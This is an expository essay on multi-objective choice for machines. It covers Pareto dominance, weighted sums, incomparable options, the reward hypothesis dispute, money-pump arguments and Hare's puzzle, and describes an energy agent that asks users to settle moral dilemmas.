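# Incomparable options in multi-objective choice, and whether machines should resolve the trade-offs

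## Objectives, dominance and options that cannot be ranked

Multi-objective choice is choice among options that differ on several things the chooser cares about. A traveller picking between a weekend in Lisbon and a weekend in Barcelona faces a small case of it, which Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses as an example: Lisbon costs less, while Barcelona has Gaudí's architecture. Anything on which the chooser scores an option is an objective, so this choice has two, affordability and architecture. Suppose that the traveller marks both out of ten, and that an agent sells the same Lisbon weekend at a higher price. With invented marks, the choice looks like this:

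| Option | Affordability | Architecture | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, booked directly | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Barcelona | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Lisbon, through the agent | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

The traveller can rule out the agent's package without deciding how much they care about money, because it offers the same buildings as the direct booking at a higher price. But Lisbon and Barcelona both stay on the list unless the traveller decides how much money a better set of buildings is worth.

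Designers of systems with several objectives can combine the objectives into a single score or leave the trade-offs to people. Wang describes planning software for self-driving cars that scores each candidate trajectory on safety, comfort, progress and energy efficiency, combines the scores using weights that engineers have set through test scenarios, and takes the trajectory with the best total. For liver transplants in the United States, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies, recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances that each would produce, and identified the policies that another policy beat on every measure. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policy makers.

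### Dominance and the Pareto front

The relation that disposes of the agent's package is Pareto dominance. One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. With m objectives, an option is a list of scores x = (x₁, …, xₘ), and if higher scores are better:

x ≻ y if and only if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i, and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one j.

The Pareto front of a set of available options X is the set of those that no available option dominates:

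PF(X) = { x in X : there is no y in X with y ≻ x }.

Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (*Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, 2024) apply these definitions to machines that learn by trial and reward, where the options are whole policies (rules for acting). Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (*Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, 2026) minimise costs instead, which reverses the inequalities. They call the undominated options the Pareto set and use "Pareto front" only for the scores of those options.

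In the table, the front consists of Barcelona and the direct Lisbon booking. The front depends on which options are available. If the direct booking sells out, the agent's package joins the front because it is cheaper than Barcelona.

Dominance behaves like a ranking in some ways. No option dominates itself, and if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. But a ranking must cover every pair of options, and dominance leaves many pairs unranked, such as Lisbon (8, 5) and Barcelona (5, 8). Mathematicians call such a relation a partial order.

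Two options are not necessarily tied when neither dominates the other, as the agent's package shows. Neither Barcelona nor the package dominates the other, and the same is true of Barcelona and the direct booking. If both pairs were ties, the package and the direct booking would also be tied, because two options that tie with a third tie with each other. But the direct booking dominates the package, so at least one of the pairs is not a tie.

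Dominance also becomes rarer as the number of objectives grows. If scores on different objectives are independent and never exactly equal, the chance that one of two options dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, where m is the number of objectives. That is one half for two objectives, one in eight for four and one in 512 for ten. Real objectives tend to be correlated, so actual figures will differ, but when a machine has many objectives, many of its options are likely to be on the Pareto front.

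### What weights change

Weights express how much each objective matters. Positive weights don't change which options dominate which, since for any w > 0, wxᵢ ≥ wyᵢ holds exactly when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ, and the same is true of the strict inequality. Doubling all the affordability marks gives the three weekends scores of (16, 5), (10, 8) and (12, 5). The direct booking still dominates the package, and Barcelona still neither dominates nor is dominated by either.

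A weight of zero is different, because it removes the objective from the comparison. If affordability has zero weight, the two Lisbon weekends score 5 each and neither dominates the other.

Positive weights are a special case of a wider result. Auger and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of each objective leaves the undominated options the same. "Strictly" matters because rounding prices to "cheap" and "dear" never reverses their order but can turn a real advantage into a tie. A dominance filter therefore needs only the order of the options on each objective separately, with no common unit or exchange rate between money and buildings.

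A weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation, does need that exchange rate. It replaces the list of scores with one number, w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ, and the last two columns of the table show that the result depends on the weights. Lisbon wins by 6.8 to 6.2 when affordability has the larger weight, Barcelona wins by the same margin when architecture does, and they tie at 6.5 when the weights are equal.

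Deschamps and colleagues work through a similar sum for a car approaching a speed bump. On speed, cost saving and comfort, braking scores (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating scores (5, −0.2, −1), so neither action dominates the other. If the passenger gives these objectives weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, braking totals 1 and accelerating totals 0, so the car should brake. For a passenger in a hurry, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, braking totals 0.34 and accelerating totals 2.24, so the car should accelerate.

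However, no set of positive weights makes the agent's package the winner. Auger and colleagues restate the standard result that an option with the best weighted sum under strictly positive weights always lies on the Pareto front. Someone who weights the objectives will therefore reject the same dominated options as someone who only filters them out, but the two will disagree about what to do with the options on the front.

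### Undominated, incomparable, uncertain

When a machine reports that neither of two options dominates the other, it is describing their scores, which is a much weaker claim than saying that neither option is better. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates because the cake does better on one objective, but any sane person would choose to prevent the Holocaust. A chapter of Rémy Chaput's doctoral thesis, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, gives a numerical example with four moral values. An action that scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) does not dominate one that scores (0.900001, 0, 0, 0), because it scores one millionth lower on the first value.

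Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Whether they are incomparable cannot be determined from their scores alone. In Wang's example, one bundle of fruit has 3 apples and 4 oranges, and another has 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither dominates the other, but one shopper may prefer the first bundle, another may be indifferent, and a third may find the two incomparable. Incomparability is therefore a relation between options, and the fact that apples and oranges are different kinds of thing does not establish it. If the objectives cover everything that matters, a dominated option is worse, so incomparable options never dominate one another.

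Uncertainty is a state of the chooser, and it can make two options seem to present a trade-off when one is better on every objective. Chaput's agent learns by trial a long-run score for each action on each moral value. These scores are called the action's interests in the thesis. Suppose the agent has tried one action many times and learned interests of (0.8, 0.7), and has tried another only once and recorded (1, 0.3). The single trial may have been lucky, and with more practice the second action may settle at (0.75, 0.3), which the first dominates. The apparent trade-off would then be an estimation error, and asking a person to resolve it would have wasted that person's time. More data can remove this kind of difficulty. The best-known test for incomparability is meant to establish whether any difficulty would remain with perfect data.

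### Sartre's student and the small-improvement test

The classic case comes from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). During the war, a pupil asked Sartre for advice. The pupil's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived only for him. He could stay with her or leave for England and join the Free French Forces.

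In Sartre's telling, the student faces considerable uncertainty as well as a conflict of values. Anything he did for his mother would certainly help her, but if he left for England he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office. One has to hold the odds fixed to isolate the conflict of values. Wang goes further and supposes that the student knows exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. Wang argues that the student may still find neither option better.

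That leaves the possibility that the options are exactly equal. The small-improvement test is a way of ruling it out:

1. Leaving is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Leaving and contributing slightly more, say by reaching his unit a month sooner, is better than simply leaving.
3. Leaving with that extra month is still not better than staying.
4. If leaving and staying were equal, anything better than leaving would also be better than staying, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equal.

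If the first three steps are true, the student's options are incomparable. His preferences then violate completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Standard decision theory assumes completeness, and its defenders argue that rationality requires it.

The reasoning in step 4 is hard to fault, so the argument depends on the judgements in steps 1 and 3. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, supports them with an example about taste. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but the eater still finds neither dessert tastier than the other. The eater has authority on what tastes better to them at that moment, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain these judgements. Chang adds that the improvement must be large enough to notice, or the result may be mere imprecision,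 and that it must be in the respect being compared. A dollar bill beside the pie would make that option more attractive but not tastier.

The three weekends followed the same pattern under dominance, since the direct booking dominated the agent's package but neither dominated Barcelona. The traveller may still be able to rank all three easily, so the test has to use judgements about which option is better overall.

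Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* keeps the option of staying fixed and varies the option of leaving. Leaving is definitely better if the journey is easy and the student's contribution is likely to be great, and staying is definitely better if the journey is very dangerous and likely to fail. This kind of incomparability is confined to a zone between these extremes, where neither option is definitely better. A small improvement to an option may leave the student in that zone, but a large enough one takes him out of it.

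A choice between incomparable options is a hard choice, whether or not it is painful or momentous. Cutting off an arm to save one's life, Chang's example, is agonising but not hard in this sense, because one option is clearly better. Choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona may be hard even though it is not momentous. Wang thinks it entirely appropriate to settle that choice arbitrarily, whereas tossing a coin over the student's mother seems out of place.

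Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. One explanation is that the options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. Chang argues that they are comparable but on a par, which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Broome argues that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that the student's options are borderline cases. The last explanation is that one of the three ordinary relations does hold between the options, but the chooser cannot tell which.

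The vocabulary is just as unsettled, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* records. Here, the broad sense of "incomparable" is neutral between the four explanations. Wang uses "incommensurable" for this sense and Broome uses "incommensurate". Chang uses "incomparable" only for the first explanation.

The test cannot decide between these explanations. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that it fails to separate strict incomparability from vagueness, and Gustafsson (2013) argues that it fails if some of its comparisons are indeterminate. If it is indeterminate whether staying is better than leaving, step 1 is not clearly true, and the conclusion is unsupported. It is safer to conclude only that a chooser who is unmoved by a clear improvement is not treating the options as a known tie, so a machine that records a tie has misdescribed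 the choice.

### What a machine should do with the rest

After a machine discards the dominated options, it or someone else must still choose among the rest. There are four main views about how to do this. One is that the machine should combine its objectives into a single weighted ranking and act on the top-ranked option.

Another view is that a machine should discard only the dominated options and leave a person to settle the conflicts among the rest. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, defend a version that spares the user most of the questions. Their agent acts on its own whenever some action meets the minimum levels its user has set for the moral values. Otherwise, it removes the dominated actions and near-duplicates and asks the user to choose from the rest. The user also specifies the range of situations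 to which the choice applies, and within that range the agent repeats the chosen action without asking again. Chaput and colleagues concede that a machine could pick at random or minimise total harm, but doubt that people would want the result.

One view, drawing on Chang's work, is that people exercise their own rational agency when they make hard choices, so machines should recognise such choices and keep out of them.

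Others would let machines settle some trade-offs, at least where a person cannot step in. Wang argues that handing every hard choice back to the driver would defeat the purpose of automated driving and could create severe safety hazards.

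## The case for one weighted ranking

A machine that cannot rank two options still does something. If a self-driving car cannot rank braking against accelerating and does neither, it keeps its current speed, which affects safety, comfort and progress. Waiting for a person to decide is also an action, and it takes time the car may not have. Whatever the machine does, it trades some of one objective for some of another. Designers who set the weights in advance can at least write down and defend trade-offs that the machine would otherwise make by accident.

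A choice between undominated options also limits the weights that could explain it. The direct Lisbon booking scored 8 for affordability and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scored 5 and 8. If w is the weight on affordability and 1 − w the weight on architecture, choosing Lisbon is consistent only with a w of at least 0.5. If Lisbon's price then rises, lowering its affordability score to 7, and the traveller switches to Barcelona, that choice is consistent only with a w of at most 0.6. Together, the two choices place w between 0.5 and 0.6, even though the traveller has never written down a weight.

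Choices that are inconsistent with every set of weights can be wasteful. Suppose a travel planner books two trips for the same client, scoring each option on affordability and architecture, in that order. For the first trip it picks (8, 5) over (7, 8), giving up three marks of architecture for one of affordability. For the second it picks (5, 8) over (8, 7), giving up three marks of affordability for one of architecture. The first choice requires w, the weight on affordability, to be at least 0.75, and the second requires it to be at most 0.25. If marks add up across trips, the client gets (13, 13), while the two rejected options would have given (15, 15). A filter that checked each booking separately for dominance would have passed both choices.

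*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves a more general result about a machine that serves two people and can choose between its policies at random. Each person's utility is a number for how much they value an outcome, and their expected utility is the probability-weighted average of that number. Every policy that is Pareto-optimal for the two people maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. So a machine that follows a Pareto-optimal policy behaves as if it had weights, even if nobody chose them.

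The last argument for weights is that a trader can exploit an agent that cannot rank some options against each other. The trader offers a series of swaps that the agent finds acceptable, and by the end the agent has paid for something it already owned.

### Options that no weights select

A well-known limitation of the weighted sum is that it can never rank some undominated options first, whatever positive weights are used. Suppose two patients need a drug, only one dose is available, and the objectives are the benefits to each patient. Option A gives the whole dose to the first patient and scores (1, 0), while option B gives it to the second and scores (0, 1). Option C splits the dose, which loses some of its effect, and scores (0.4, 0.4). Neither A nor B dominates C, because each leaves one patient with nothing.

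With weight w on the first patient, A totals w, B totals 1 − w, and C totals 0.4 whatever the weight. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so C never wins. On a graph of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the shape the options form.

A defender of weighted sums can reply that C should lose, because tossing a coin between A and B gives each patient an expected benefit of 0.5, compared with 0.4 under C. Critch and Russell's result depends on this kind of mixing, which makes every point on the line between A and B available and so removes C from the front. If the same two patients need the drug every month, alternating between A and B gives each of them more than splitting it would. But if there is only ever one dose, the coin toss leaves one patient with nothing, and many people would accept a smaller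 total to prevent that.

Another reply is to change the scores before adding them. If the machine takes the square root of each benefit, A and B keep their scores and C rises to about 0.63 on each objective. C then wins for any w between about 0.37 and 0.63. Square roots are strictly increasing, so, by the result of Auger and colleagues, they don't change which options are on the Pareto front, only which of those options a weighted sum can select. Ranking options by the benefit to the worse-off patient would also select C. The blind spot therefore comes from adding raw scores, and a designer can avoid it while keeping a single ranking.

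However, the designer then has to choose a curve as well as weights, and the curve determines how much equality is worth. If the scores already measure how each patient values gambles, both patients would prefer the coin toss to the split (C), but the curve can still lead the machine to choose the split.

### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers have debated how much one number can express most actively in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004 holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough*, proposing that all the abilities associated with intelligence serve to maximise reward.

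Silver's group claimed that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as quoted in Vamplew and colleagues' reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). The group regarded multi-objective learning as a method for special cases and preferred the general method of maximising one total. Vamplew and colleagues, who had argued in 2018 that aligning a machine with human values is a problem with several objectives, answered that some aspects of intelligence need several rewards and that relying on one risks unsafe or unethical behaviour.

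*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the machine's latest situation and action. In one such task, a machine must turn left in one room and right in another, but either room can be the one where it turns left. Rewarding left in the first room and right in the second makes one acceptable pattern best, but no set of rewards makes both acceptable patterns better than both unacceptable ones. The obstacle here is the lack of memory, and a suitable reward exists if the machine records which way it turned last time.

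Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. One Markov reward, with a suitable discount on the future, captures the goal if and only if the preference meets five conditions:

- Completeness, here applied to lotteries.
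- Transitivity: an agent that likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, likes x at least as much as z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if y lies between x and z in the agent's ranking, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, γ, that depends only on that step.

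The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive expected utility. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

Some multi-objective goals fail conditions other than completeness. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a minimum can violate independence and continuity. Suppose a delivery robot must be as fast as possible with an average safety score of at least zero. A fast route scores 10 for speed and −1 for safety, and a slow one scores 2 and 1, so the robot must prefer the slow route. Now mix each route, half and half, with a third that scores 0 for speed and 2 for safety. The fast mixture averages 5 and 0.5, and the slow one averages 1 and 1.5. Both are safe enough, so the robot now prefers the fast mixture, which violates independence. The ethical thresholds in Chaput's work are similar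 minimum demands, so a designer who wants them may already have a goal that a single reward can't express.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that, because completeness is one of the conditions, a reward function can encode only goals that rule out incomparability. The paper recommends continuing to use rewards while being aware of what the conditions exclude and open to other ways of describing goals. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, now says that the truth of the reward hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

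Neither side of the original dispute won outright. One reward is enough for goals that meet the five conditions, but whether a machine's goals should meet them is a separate question. Completeness is the condition that matters for incomparable options.

### People with different beliefs

Even if every person a machine serves has complete preferences, fixed weights can leave them all worse off when they disagree about facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) first proved this, using cases such as a couple who buy a domestic robot together. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a cake.

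Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Suppose they tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 if the robot always splits the cake.

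A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't carry out this plan. With weight r on Alice, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The colour doesn't affect these totals, so the robot always splits the cake if r is between one third and two thirds, and always gives Alice all of it if r is higher. At the two borderline values, the robot is indifferent between two of the divisions and could use the colour to choose, but Critch and Russell show that every fixed weight still leaves at least one person expecting less than 27.

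Their theorem gives the rule that works. The robot must use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person, and multiply each person's weight by the probability their beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

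When the two people share the same beliefs, their weights never move, and the rule reduces to the fixed weighted sum of people's utilities in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Even when beliefs differ, the robot maximises one weighted sum over its whole plan, with weights fixed at the start. The rule doesn't allow the robot to apply those starting weights afresh at each decision, but it is compatible with a single ranking of plans.

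It is less clear that people should want such a plan. If Alice and Bob both thought red and green equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each, less than half a cake would be. They agree to it only because each expects the other to lose. The shift in weights also affects later decisions, so a partner who is bad at predicting the weather could lose influence over what the household robot cooks. Critch and Russell assume that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they leave open how people would agree on the starting weights.

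### The money pump

Critch's theorem and the reward hypothesis leave open whether an agent may have gaps in its preferences. Money pumps are the main argument against allowing such gaps. The traveller prefers the direct Lisbon booking (A) to the same weekend through the booking agent (A−), and finds Barcelona (B) incomparable to both.

1. The traveller holds A.
2. A trader offers B in exchange. The traveller doesn't prefer A to B, so accepting seems fine.
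3. The trader then offers A− in exchange for B. The traveller doesn't prefer B to A−, so accepting again seems fine.
4. The traveller now has the Lisbon weekend at a higher price, and could have kept the cheaper booking by doing nothing.

This could not happen to someone who gives each option a single score. They would accept both swaps only if they scored B at least as high as A, and A− at least as high as B. A− would then score at least as high as A, which contradicts their preference for A over A−.

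The simple pump is weaker than it looks, as Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Nothing forces the traveller to accept either swap. They might stop at Barcelona, and then the trader has only exchanged one holiday for another. A cautious traveller who knows both offers in advance would also refuse the first, because accepting B might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything better than A.

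Gustafsson therefore builds a longer pump that exploits this caution. The traveller starts with A and knows that up to four offers are coming. Accepting any offer ends the sequence, and refusing them all means keeping A. The marks are again made up.

| Offer | What the traveller gets by accepting | Affordability | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−, Lisbon through the agent | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | A−−, the same with an extra fee | 5.5 | 5 |
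| 3 | B, Barcelona | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | B−, Barcelona with an extra fee | 4.5 | 8 |

The traveller reasons backwards from offer 4. There, A and B− are incomparable, so the traveller might take either. Refusing offer 3 could lead to B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything the traveller prefers to B, so a cautious traveller would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between A−− and B, which are also incomparable, so the traveller might take either. Refusing offer 1 could lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything the traveller prefers to A−. So the cautious traveller accepts offer 1 and pays more for a weekend they already had.

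Gustafsson lists ten premises for this argument, compared with six for the parallel argument that preferences must not run in a circle. One of the ten, decision-tree separability, holds that only the options still ahead should matter to a choice, not those the traveller has already turned down. Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that conclusions like this are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

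### Replies to the pump

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimal options, which are at least as good as every alternative, from maximal options, which no alternative beats. When two options are incomparable, neither is optimal but both are maximal. A donkey that cannot rank two haystacks may therefore eat from either, but it may not starve, because starving is worse than both. This answers the argument that a machine without a complete ranking cannot act, but not the money pump argument, because a traveller who picks any maximal option at each step can still go from A to B to A−.

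Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of expected utility theory holds without completeness. A utility function can still give a higher number to whatever the agent prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Later theorists represented such an agent by a set of utility functions and said that it prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks that option higher. A range of weights can represent incomplete preferences in the same way. If w may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, A ranks above A− at every weight, but A ranks above B at some weights and below it at others. Incomplete preferences can therefore be as precise as complete ones, but this representation gives no rule for choosing between options that the functions rank differently.

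One cautious rule is to accept a swap only for something strictly better. An agent with this rule refuses B at the start of the simple pump and keeps A. But suppose it holds A−, and the trader will offer B for A− and then A for B. The agent refuses B, so it never gets the chance to take A. John Wentworth and David Lorell used cases like this in *Why not subagents* to argue that an agent must maximise utility if it is to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley replied in the comments that they had considered only one, short-sighted rule for incomplete preferences.

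Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, proposes a better rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, which takes account of rejected options. At each point, the agent discards any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan or than one available earlier. It may follow any plan that remains. In the simple pump, an agent that has swapped A for B will refuse A−, because it could have had A. In the four-offer pump, it can end up only with A or B. In the case that defeats the cautious rule, it accepts B and may then go on to A. Petersen proves that, under fairly general conditions, an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

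The rule also prevents the wasteful pair of bookings, since a planner that compares whole plans would discard the plan that gives the client (13, 13). Bradley's *Pick the sugar* reaches a similar conclusion from a puzzle about choosing between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari. It argues that agents can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a sequence of choices.

Wentworth objected in the comments on Petersen's post that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. If so, it does have weights, which it chose at random. Petersen answers that a complete ranking would predict the agent's choices badly. Suppose the agent picks B from a set containing A−, A and B. If we infer that it is indifferent between A and B, we should expect it always to choose B+, a slightly cheaper Barcelona weekend, over A. But the agent finds A and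 B+ incomparable and may well choose A.

Both views are partly right. Once the agent has committed to a plan, an observer can usually find weights that fit its behavior, as Critch and Russell's result suggests. Before that, several plans are open to it, and it has no reason to resist someone else choosing among them.

Remembering rejected options can gradually close some of these gaps. Suppose the agent gave up A for B without knowing that anyone would offer A−. When the offer comes, the rule makes it keep B, as if it preferred Barcelona to the agent's package. Petersen proves that this can't happen unless new options appear, and that even then some choices always remain open. However, the proof for new options assumes that two options comparable to a third are comparable to each other. Pareto dominance doesn't satisfy this assumption, since Lisbon (8, 5) and Barcelona (5, 8) both dominate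 a weekend scoring (4, 4) but aren't comparable to each other. A machine that filters by dominance therefore can't assume that some choices will always remain open.

Gustafsson rejects the appeal to memory. A traveller who holds B can no longer have A, so the loss of A is a sunk cost, and it seems irrational to let it affect the choice between B and A−. He considers a milder rule, under which the traveller keeps to a plan unless they prefer to leave it. He accepts that this rule would block the four-offer pump if rationality required following it, but he can't see why rationality would require that. The traveller had ruled out B− only because B was better, and at offer 4 B is no longer available.

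This may be right about what rationality requires of people, but it is a weak reason to give a machine weights. Even by Gustafsson's standards, keeping A at offer 4 is permissible, so a machine that always does so never acts against its preferences, and it never loses money. Its designer can make it keep A without proving that every rational agent must. Gustafsson also relies on the principle that preferences are irrational if they would force a mistake in even one possible situation, however unlikely. A designer has more reason to ask how often the machine will meet such a trader and whether it can record what it has turned down. Exploitation is a real danger for a machine that filters options afresh at every step and remembers nothing, but either weights or a memory will remove that danger.

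### Hare's puzzle

Uncertainty creates a difficulty that memory does not solve. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes someone who has no preference between A and B, even after a slight improvement to either, as in the small-improvement test. Suppose the traveller must choose between two tickets before a fair coin lands, and one ticket comes with a small voucher.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
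| Plain | Lisbon (8, 5) | Barcelona (5, 8) |
| With voucher | Barcelona (5.5, 8) | Lisbon (8.5, 5) |

One plausible rule, stochastic dominance, favours the second ticket, which includes a voucher, because both tickets give an even chance of each city and the voucher improves either trip. Another plausible rule, statewise maximality, compares the tickets separately for each result of the coin. The traveller doesn't prefer Barcelona with a voucher to plain Lisbon if the coin lands heads, or Lisbon with a voucher to plain Barcelona if it lands tails. They know in advance that they won't prefer the second ticket's outcome, so it seems permissible not to prefer that ticket now.

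For a machine that filters by dominance, the answer depends on when it averages the marks. The plain ticket has expected marks of (6.5, 6.5), and the ticket with the voucher has (7, 6.5). If the machine averages first and then filters, the second ticket dominates. If it compares the tickets separately for heads and for tails, neither dominates in either case, and it keeps both. A designer might make this choice without noticing, but it determines whether the machine settles the matter or treats it as a hard choice.

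*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues for taking the voucher, as do Francis and Gustafsson (2025) in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. The best-known opposing argument is that the traveller may defer to their fully informed future self, who will not prefer the second ticket. Francis and Gustafsson reply with an example of two tickets to Lisbon, one that comes with a voucher if a coin lands heads and another that comes with a voucher if it lands tails. The traveller's future self will certainly prefer one of them, but it would be absurd not to be indifferent beforehand. So people can't always adopt attitudes they know they will have later, and defenders of deference have to explain why this attitude is an exception.

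Francis and Gustafsson also look at the reasons behind the preferences. Their example uses the careers of lawyer and poet, with an extra dollar of salary in place of the voucher. Both gambles offer the same chances of fulfilling work, and the extra dollar gives the sweetened gamble higher average pay, so everything the chooser cares about is either balanced or in its favour. This seems the stronger argument because it depends on what makes the outcomes attractive, whereas statewise maximality gives weight to the mere fact that the chooser cannot rank them.

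The same reasoning can rank a gamble against a sure thing when none of the individual outcomes are ranked against each other. In another of their examples, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts should take the first job, even if they would not prefer it to either of the other packages on its own.

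Agents with incomplete preferences still face difficulties even if they take the voucher. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds on Hare's puzzle and proves that no decision theory for such agents can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that each look plausible. A machine with one complete ranking avoids Hare's puzzle. If it ranks Lisbon at least as high as Barcelona, then Lisbon with a voucher beats plain Barcelona on tails. If it ranks Barcelona higher, then Barcelona with a voucher beats plain Lisbon on heads. The second ticket therefore wins for at least one result of the coin, so statewise maximality no longer permits the machine to pass it up.

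## The case for discarding only dominated options and asking a person

Chaput's thesis chapter, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, uses an example to show what is lost when a machine combines several scores into one. The machine has learned how well three actions serve two moral values, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first action half satisfies both values, while each of the others satisfies one value completely and the other not at all. All three average 0.5, so a machine that compares only the averages may as well pick one at random. Taking the lowest score instead of the average also loses information, since (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both become 0.2.

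Unequal weights would break the tie, but the user still wouldn't learn what the machine had given up. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the three actions total 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so the machine takes the second action and gives up the second value entirely. Chaput and colleagues add that weights leave the decision to engineers, make behaviour harder to explain and can't adjust when a user's priorities change. A person who can't stand the cold might put comfort before ecology in winter but not in summer, and would have to foresee every such circumstance to set the weights in advance.

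Asking the user to choose among the undominated actions is practical only if the agent has reliable scores, a short list of options and a way to avoid asking the same question repeatedly.

### Building the list of actions

The agent manages energy for one building in a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network whose members share power. At each step it receives 11 numbers describing the situation, such as its battery charge and the energy available in the grid. It outputs six numbers that set how it uses its battery, the local grid and the national grid. Separate judging programs reward it for well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability.

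From these rewards the agent estimates each action's interests, its long-run scores on the four values. After every action it updates the interest Q for each value k:

Qₖ ← (1 − α)Qₖ + α(rₖ + γQ′ₖ)

Here rₖ is the reward the agent just received on that value, and Q′ₖ is the interest of its expected next action, measured on the same value. The discount γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

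The agent improves its actions by making small random changes and keeping those that do better. With four scores, it isn't obvious what counts as better, so Chaput trains five versions of the agent, called exploration profiles, each of which weights the four values differently. One gives every value a weight of 0.25. Each of the others gives 0.9 to one value and about 0.033 to each of the rest, so that a change that leaves the main value alone and improves another still counts as an improvement. The weights guide the search, and Chaput stresses that they never choose an action for the user.

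All this happens in a training phase before anyone uses the system. During training, the agent always picks the action it has tried least often in the current situation. If it kept returning to promising actions, it would have poor estimates of the others and might ask its user about a trade-off that was only noise. Picking the least-tried action cut the average standard deviation of trials per action within a situation from 2.4 under random selection to 0.4. After training, the agent stops learning and pools nine actions from each profile, which gives 45 options at every step.

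Interests grow during training, so a user cannot judge an interest of 6 by itself. The agent therefore also computes a theoretical interest, using the same update but assuming a perfect reward of 1 each time. An interest of 6 is good if the theoretical interest is 7 and mediocre if it is 11. The ratio of actual to theoretical interest lies between 0 and 1, and users state their demands on this scale.

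### Deciding what counts as a dilemma

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, describe an ethical dilemma as a situation with no satisfying decision, where any choice overrides some moral principle. Their examples of machines that may face hard decisions include a rescue robot choosing which earthquake victims to help first and a care robot balancing its user's privacy against nursing needs. In Bonnemains's 2019 doctoral thesis, which Chaput quotes, a dilemma must involve at least two possible decisions, each unsatisfactory in itself or in its consequences. Bonnemains and colleagues modelled how different ethical frameworks judge dilemmas, but set aside how a machine could recognise one.

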